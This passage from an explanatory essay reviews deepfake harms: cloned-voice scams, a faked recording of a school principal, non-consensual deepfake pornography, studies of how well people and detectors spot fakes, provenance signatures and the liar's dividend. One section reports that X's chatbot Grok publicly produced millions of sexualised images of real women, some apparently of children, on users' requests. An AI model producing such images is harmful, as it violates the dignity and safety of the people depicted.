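In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Florida got a call from a sobbing woman who sounded like her daughter and said she had caused a car crash. Brightwell handed $15,000 in cash to a courier. The parents of Benjamin Perkin, a Canadian, lost C$21,000 after a similar call in a voice they believed was his. In both cases the caller posed as the child, the reverse of Saxena's example.

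Voice cloning can rarely be proved in such cases because the victims seldom have a recording. Criminals were also running the "grandparent scam" long before voice cloning, relying on tears, a bad phone line and a frightened listener. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in losses to all impostor scams in 2024, but did not say how many used a synthetic voice. In its report for 2025, the FBI gave a separate count of complaints that mentioned AI for the first time. It received more than 22,000, with losses of about $893 million, but that total includes investment fraud and other schemes as well as cloned voices. Many victims also don't report fraud.

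Companies have lost more in single cases. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the first email but was reassured by the familiar faces on the call. The thieves had combined fake video and fake audio, as Solon expected people to do in politics.

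Saxena's other fear, that an invented recording would defame someone, came true at Pikesville High School in Maryland. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats serious enough for the police to guard his home. The police did not announce that the recording was fake until April, when they charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whose contract Eiswert had been considering not renewing. Darien later accepted a conviction and a four-month sentence without admitting guilt.

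A written rumour would probably not have done this to Eiswert. The recording contained specific words in what sounded like his voice, and few of the people who heard it online knew him. Jenkins's remark explains this case less well than it explains elections. Saxena's claim about private victims is well supported, though nobody knows how much of the money lost to impostors is due to cloned voices.

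### The harm that did not depend on belief

Solon treated fakes as a problem of deception, which may be why she overlooked sexual imagery. Putting a woman's face into pornography harms her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

In September 2019, the Amsterdam company Deeptrace published the first systematic count of deepfakes. It found 14,678 videos online, nearly twice as many as nine months earlier, and classed 96 percent as non-consensual pornography. All the people shown in the pornographic videos were women. Deeptrace found many of these videos on sites devoted to deepfake pornography, so the exact share depends on where it looked, but correcting for this could not plausibly make political fakes the larger group.

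The two sorts of harm can overlap. In April 2018, strangers circulated a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist critical of the ruling party, along with her phone number. She wrote that she was taken to hospital with palpitations and afterwards censored herself online. Abusers later targeted people with no public role, using "nudification" apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used one on photographs of more than 20 girls, some as young as 11.

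The largest known episode began at the end of December 2025. X users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimated total is far more than the 78 entries in WIRED's collection for the 2024 elections, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because WIRED's collection lists only cases that journalists noticed.

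Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and British and EU regulators opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying users and then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Lawmakers have since targeted both the images and the tools used to make them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That was almost nine years after Cole's first report on deepfake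 pornography.

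## Can people still tell real recordings from fake ones, and do they believe the real ones?

Solon's first claim was that people might find good fakes very hard to detect. Researchers usually test this by mixing genuine and synthetic clips and asking people which are which. If half the clips are fake, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 percent, so 60 percent is only slightly better than chance.

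### Experiments with cloned voices and generated video

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from two recorded answers each. They used ElevenLabs, the commercial service behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. In one experiment, 300 listeners heard short clips one at a time and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices.

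In a task closer to answering the phone, another 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They were not told that some of the voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, they answered "same person" about 80 percent of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11 percent of the pairs in which two real people had similar voices, so listeners weren't just agreeing with everything.

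Listeners in a smaller study were even less able to tell the difference. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 50 listeners in Britain 40 real voices and 40 clones, each made from about four minutes of speech. The listeners judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be chance. The team had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which took away one of the cues that exposed Lyrebird's samples in 2017.

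The listeners didn't know any of these speakers. People may do better with public figures, whose manner they know. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80 percent of the time, but that study predates current video generators. In their own experiment, listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 973 American adults could tell real video from AI-generated video in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Average accuracy was 62.5 percent. The lowest-scoring quarter of viewers got 45 percent right, which put them around the 13th percentile, but before the test they had on average placed themselves at the 59th. Viewers who were overconfident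 in their judgments were also more willing to share clips they thought were real.

How well people spot a fake clip depends a good deal on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips, and the viewers' overall accuracy was 60 percent. They spotted 79 percent of the clips that a program had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had made from a written prompt.

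Solon's first claim is therefore correct for short recordings of strangers and for ordinary scenes without sound. The evidence is weaker for her main example, a well-known politician making a speech, because neither video study tested it.

### The article's checks, one at a time

Her fifth claim was that newsrooms have ways to check. Jenkins suggested looking at lighting and shadows first. In 2017, a forger usually altered part of an existing video, so the new face had to match the light in the old scene. Veo 3 and Sora 2 can generate the whole frame, which leaves no join between old and new footage to find. They are also trained on real footage, and as they get better at imitating how light falls, viewers have fewer mistakes to notice. An impossible shadow is still good evidence of a fake, but a clip with believable shadows could be real or fake.

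Proportions have the same weakness. A hand that is too large or a door that is too small for the person beside it can expose a fake clip, but a forger who sees the mistake can generate the clip again. The designers who worked with Sarfraz and colleagues made several versions of each clip and kept the best. Real footage can look wrong too, because a wide-angle lens stretches objects near the edge of the picture.

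Jenkins's remaining check was whether sound and picture are in sync. This made sense for the Obama video, but it is less useful against Veo 3 and Sora 2, which generate both together. Genuine video can also slip out of sync, for instance over a poor connection. In an experiment reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers liked a video less when it was out of sync, but this made little difference to whether they thought someone had altered it. Some suspected even the unaltered version.

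Solon's own checks, such as place and weather, compare a clip with facts about the event, so they don't depend on picture quality. If a clip shows sunshine on a day when the weather station recorded rain, it is wrong even if the picture is sharp.

A careful forger can still get the buildings and sky right by generating a video from a genuine photograph. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) used Veo 3.1 to generate a new version of a real video from its first frame and a description of the scene.

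Witnesses are harder to fake than images. In May 2023, an image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and US share prices briefly dipped. The local fire department said there had been no explosion, and investigators pointed out that nobody else had posted pictures of a blast in such a busy area. A forger would have to invent many consistent witnesses as well as a picture to get past this check.

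A secret recording of a conversation has no skyline, weather or crowd to check, which made the fake recordings of Šimečka in Slovakia and Eiswert in Maryland difficult to assess. Solon's checks have held up better over time than Jenkins's, and her fifth claim remains true for public events. It is much less reassuring about private audio, which is now among the easiest things to fake.

### Detection software and the Myanmar minister

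Automatic detectors often do well in the laboratory but can be less reliable outside it. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and report accuracies of 80 to 90 percent on video for a common type of detector. These programs learn from real and fake clips, partly by picking up the traces that particular generators leave. A new generator leaves different traces, and social networks compress videos in ways that can erase the traces a detector has learned.

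TrueMedia.org, an American non-profit that ran a free detection service, tested detectors on a collection of real and fake media that circulated in 2024. The collection included 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower on video and 48 percent lower on audio than they had on older test collections. On the scale used, a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so a drop of that size removes most of a detector's usefulness. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones but worse than human forensic analysts.

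Untrained people are sometimes better than detection software at spotting fakes. *FakeParts* (2025) describes a test in which 80 people labelled 20 clips each and were right 75.3 percent of the time, more often than any of the automatic methods. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also found that people did better than a detector on video, but worse on still pictures of faces.

An early example of this problem came from Myanmar. In March 2021, the month after the army seized power, military television broadcast a video of Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of the Yangon region. He said he had given money and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader the army had overthrown. His voice sounded odd and his lips did not seem to match it, so many people decided the video was a deepfake. Some ran it through a free online detector and shared screenshots of the result, which rated it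 almost certainly fake.

Sam Gregory of Witness, which helps people use video to defend human rights, consulted forensic specialists. They thought the video was more likely to be real and the statement forced. Poor sound and heavy compression could explain the strange look of the lips and the detector's score. Reporters could not question the minister freely because he was in custody. He later repeated the accusation in a closed court, which makes a deepfake less likely but doesn't show that he spoke willingly either time.

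People argued publicly about whether software had made the video. A perfect detector would have settled that, but not the more important question of whether the army had coerced the man in it.

### What provenance data can show

Provenance data records where a file came from. The Economist described the idea in July 2017, and several companies have since built it. The main standard is C2PA, whose backers include Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft.

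A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a record to the file of what made it and how it was edited. It calculates a short fingerprint of the file's contents and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches it.

A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the people in it were acting honestly. A signed video of Phyo Min Thein could have proved that an army camera filmed him, but not that he was free to speak. Someone can also get a valid signature on a fake by using a signing camera to film it on a screen. Cameras can have faults too. In 2025, Nikon withdrew its certificates after a photographer got one of its camera models to sign a picture that it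 should not have signed.

The lack of provenance data proves almost nothing, because most genuine recordings have none and many platforms remove it. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with this data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Invisible watermarks, which Google puts into Veo's output, may survive better, but IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces* objected years ago that not every maker will follow the same rules. Provenance data is very useful to a news organisation that wants to prove its own footage is genuine, but it helps much less with an anonymous clip on Telegram.

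### Deception, doubt and denial

Solon's sixth claim was that we would soon have to question everything we see and hear. Discussions of this tend to merge three outcomes that can occur separately: believing a fake, becoming less sure about recordings in general, and rejecting a genuine recording.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, of Loughborough University, tested whether a fake video deceives people or leaves them unsure, in an experiment with 2,005 people in Britain. They used BuzzFeed's fake video of Obama insulting Trump. Some participants saw a clip of four or 26 seconds that did not reveal that the video was fake, and others saw the full video, in which Jordan Peele appears and explains how it was faked. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever used that insult about Trump. About 15 percent of those who saw the four-second clip said yes, as did 16 percent for the longer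 clip and 17 percent for the full video. The short clips did not deceive more people than the full video, but they left more people unsure. Between 35 and 37 percent of those who saw them answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the explanation.

People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. This is the study's most quoted result, but it is weak. The groups that saw the misleading clips did not, as a whole, trust the news measurably less than the group that saw the full video. Some people may also have answered "I don't know" because they couldn't know what Obama says in private.

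Convincing fakes can also make people doubt real recordings. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real voices in two separate experiments. Listeners called 81 percent of the real voices human when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, which were easier to spot, but only 62 percent when the others were good clones.

Such mistakes matter more outside the laboratory, where fakes are usually a minority. If 50 of every 1,000 clips in someone's feed were AI-generated, viewers who judged every clip with the accuracy Xue and colleagues measured would correctly identify about 31 of the fakes. They would also call about 347 genuine clips fake, so more than nine in ten of the clips they called fake would be real.

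This doesn't mean people now assume everything is fake. Xue and colleagues found no significant bias towards answering "real" or "fake". Sarfraz and colleagues reported a bias towards suspecting AI, but by their own averages viewers answered "AI" about 47 percent of the time, although half the clips were AI-generated.

### Does it pay to cry "fake"?

Solon's article doesn't cover what Chesney and Citron call the "liar's dividend", the benefit a liar gets from denying that a genuine recording is real. The readers' editor at Solon's newspaper, The Guardian, discussed a draft of their paper in *The liar's dividend, and other challenges of deep-fake news* (2018). Chesney and Citron argued in the draft that such denials become more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes.

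The best test of whether people still believe real recordings comes from five experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), summarised in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*. More than 15,000 American adults took part. They learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing, either by reading a report or, in two of the experiments, by watching the video. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story or video fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

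Both replies were effective against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

The same tactic mostly failed against video. It had no significant effect in February 2021. In November 2022, blaming opponents brought a modest gain, while appealing to general uncertainty again had no significant effect. The gain fits Chesney and Citron's prediction, since people knew more about deepfakes by then, but the second experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger. Schiff and colleagues did not test audio alone, although denials of audio might be the most believable. They also have not shown that calling something fake works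 better than an ordinary denial, since the two worked about equally well in their comparison.

Later evidence is scarce, and the most relevant case comes from the war in Sudan. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines reactions to a leaked recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol. He claimed in July 2023 that AI had made the recording, but investigators found it authentic. Of 105 popular comments under his statement, 91 percent expressed distrust of the statement and 2 percent accepted it. Popular comments on X are not a representative sample of the Sudanese public, and many of the commenters already disliked Ardol. Some also argued that AI could not imitate three people talking over each other with a satnav in the background. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be a poor reason to reject such a claim now.

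People do not automatically accept a politician's claim that a recording is fake. Video was still fairly good protection against such claims in 2022, but nobody seems to have repeated the American experiments since Veo 3 and Sora 2 appeared.

### Proof of life

Police now also have to consider that a recording may be fake. In February 2026, 84-year-old Nancy Guthrie disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona. Her daughter Savannah, a television presenter, appealed for proof that her mother was alive and mentioned how easily people can manipulate voices and images. As Ortutay and White (2026) reported in *In the disappearance of Savannah Guthrie's mom*, Heith Janke, the head of the FBI's Phoenix office, told reporters that investigators could no longer "just take a video and trust that that's proof of life".

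The police had not said that anyone had sent them a deepfake of her. Janke was responding to the possibility, and he had good reason to, because the FBI had warned in December that people posing as kidnappers could supply convincing photos or videos. His remark shows how fakes can make genuine recordings less valuable without deceiving anybody. A genuine video from a kidnapper would now need support, such as an answer that only the missing person could know.

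The investigators would no longer accept a video without further checks, but they weren't cynical, because they still wanted evidence. This also isn't a liar's dividend, because nobody was denying a recording to escape blame.

### Do warnings make things worse?

If fear of fakes is harmful, articles like Solon's may have added to the problem. The best evidence for this objection comes from John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, who warned participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that any video was fake, including the real ones, and did not help them spot the fakes.

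Other results are more encouraging. The full version of BuzzFeed's video, which included a warning about deepfakes, left people less unsure than the clips without one. Schiff and colleagues generally found no loss of trust in the media after politicians falsely claimed that something was fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), people watched real and fake statements by Biden that were labeled as such. They later correctly remembered about 94 percent of the fakes and 84 percent of the real statements.

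These findings can be reconciled, because BuzzFeed's explanation and the Biden labels identified a specific recording as false, while the warnings that Ternovski and colleagues used said only that a recording might be false and gave people no reliable way to find out. Solon's article listed some checks but also told readers to question everything. There is no good evidence that such reporting caused a lasting fall in trust, and its influence would be hard to separate from that of the fakes.

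The sixth claim was largely right as a forecast, because how a recording looks or sounds is no longer enough to show that it is genuine. But the claim was too broad to be good advice, since people who suspect every clip will reject many real ones. The readers' editor's 2018 column gave a better rule: "Be wary in proportion to the gravity of what's being claimed".
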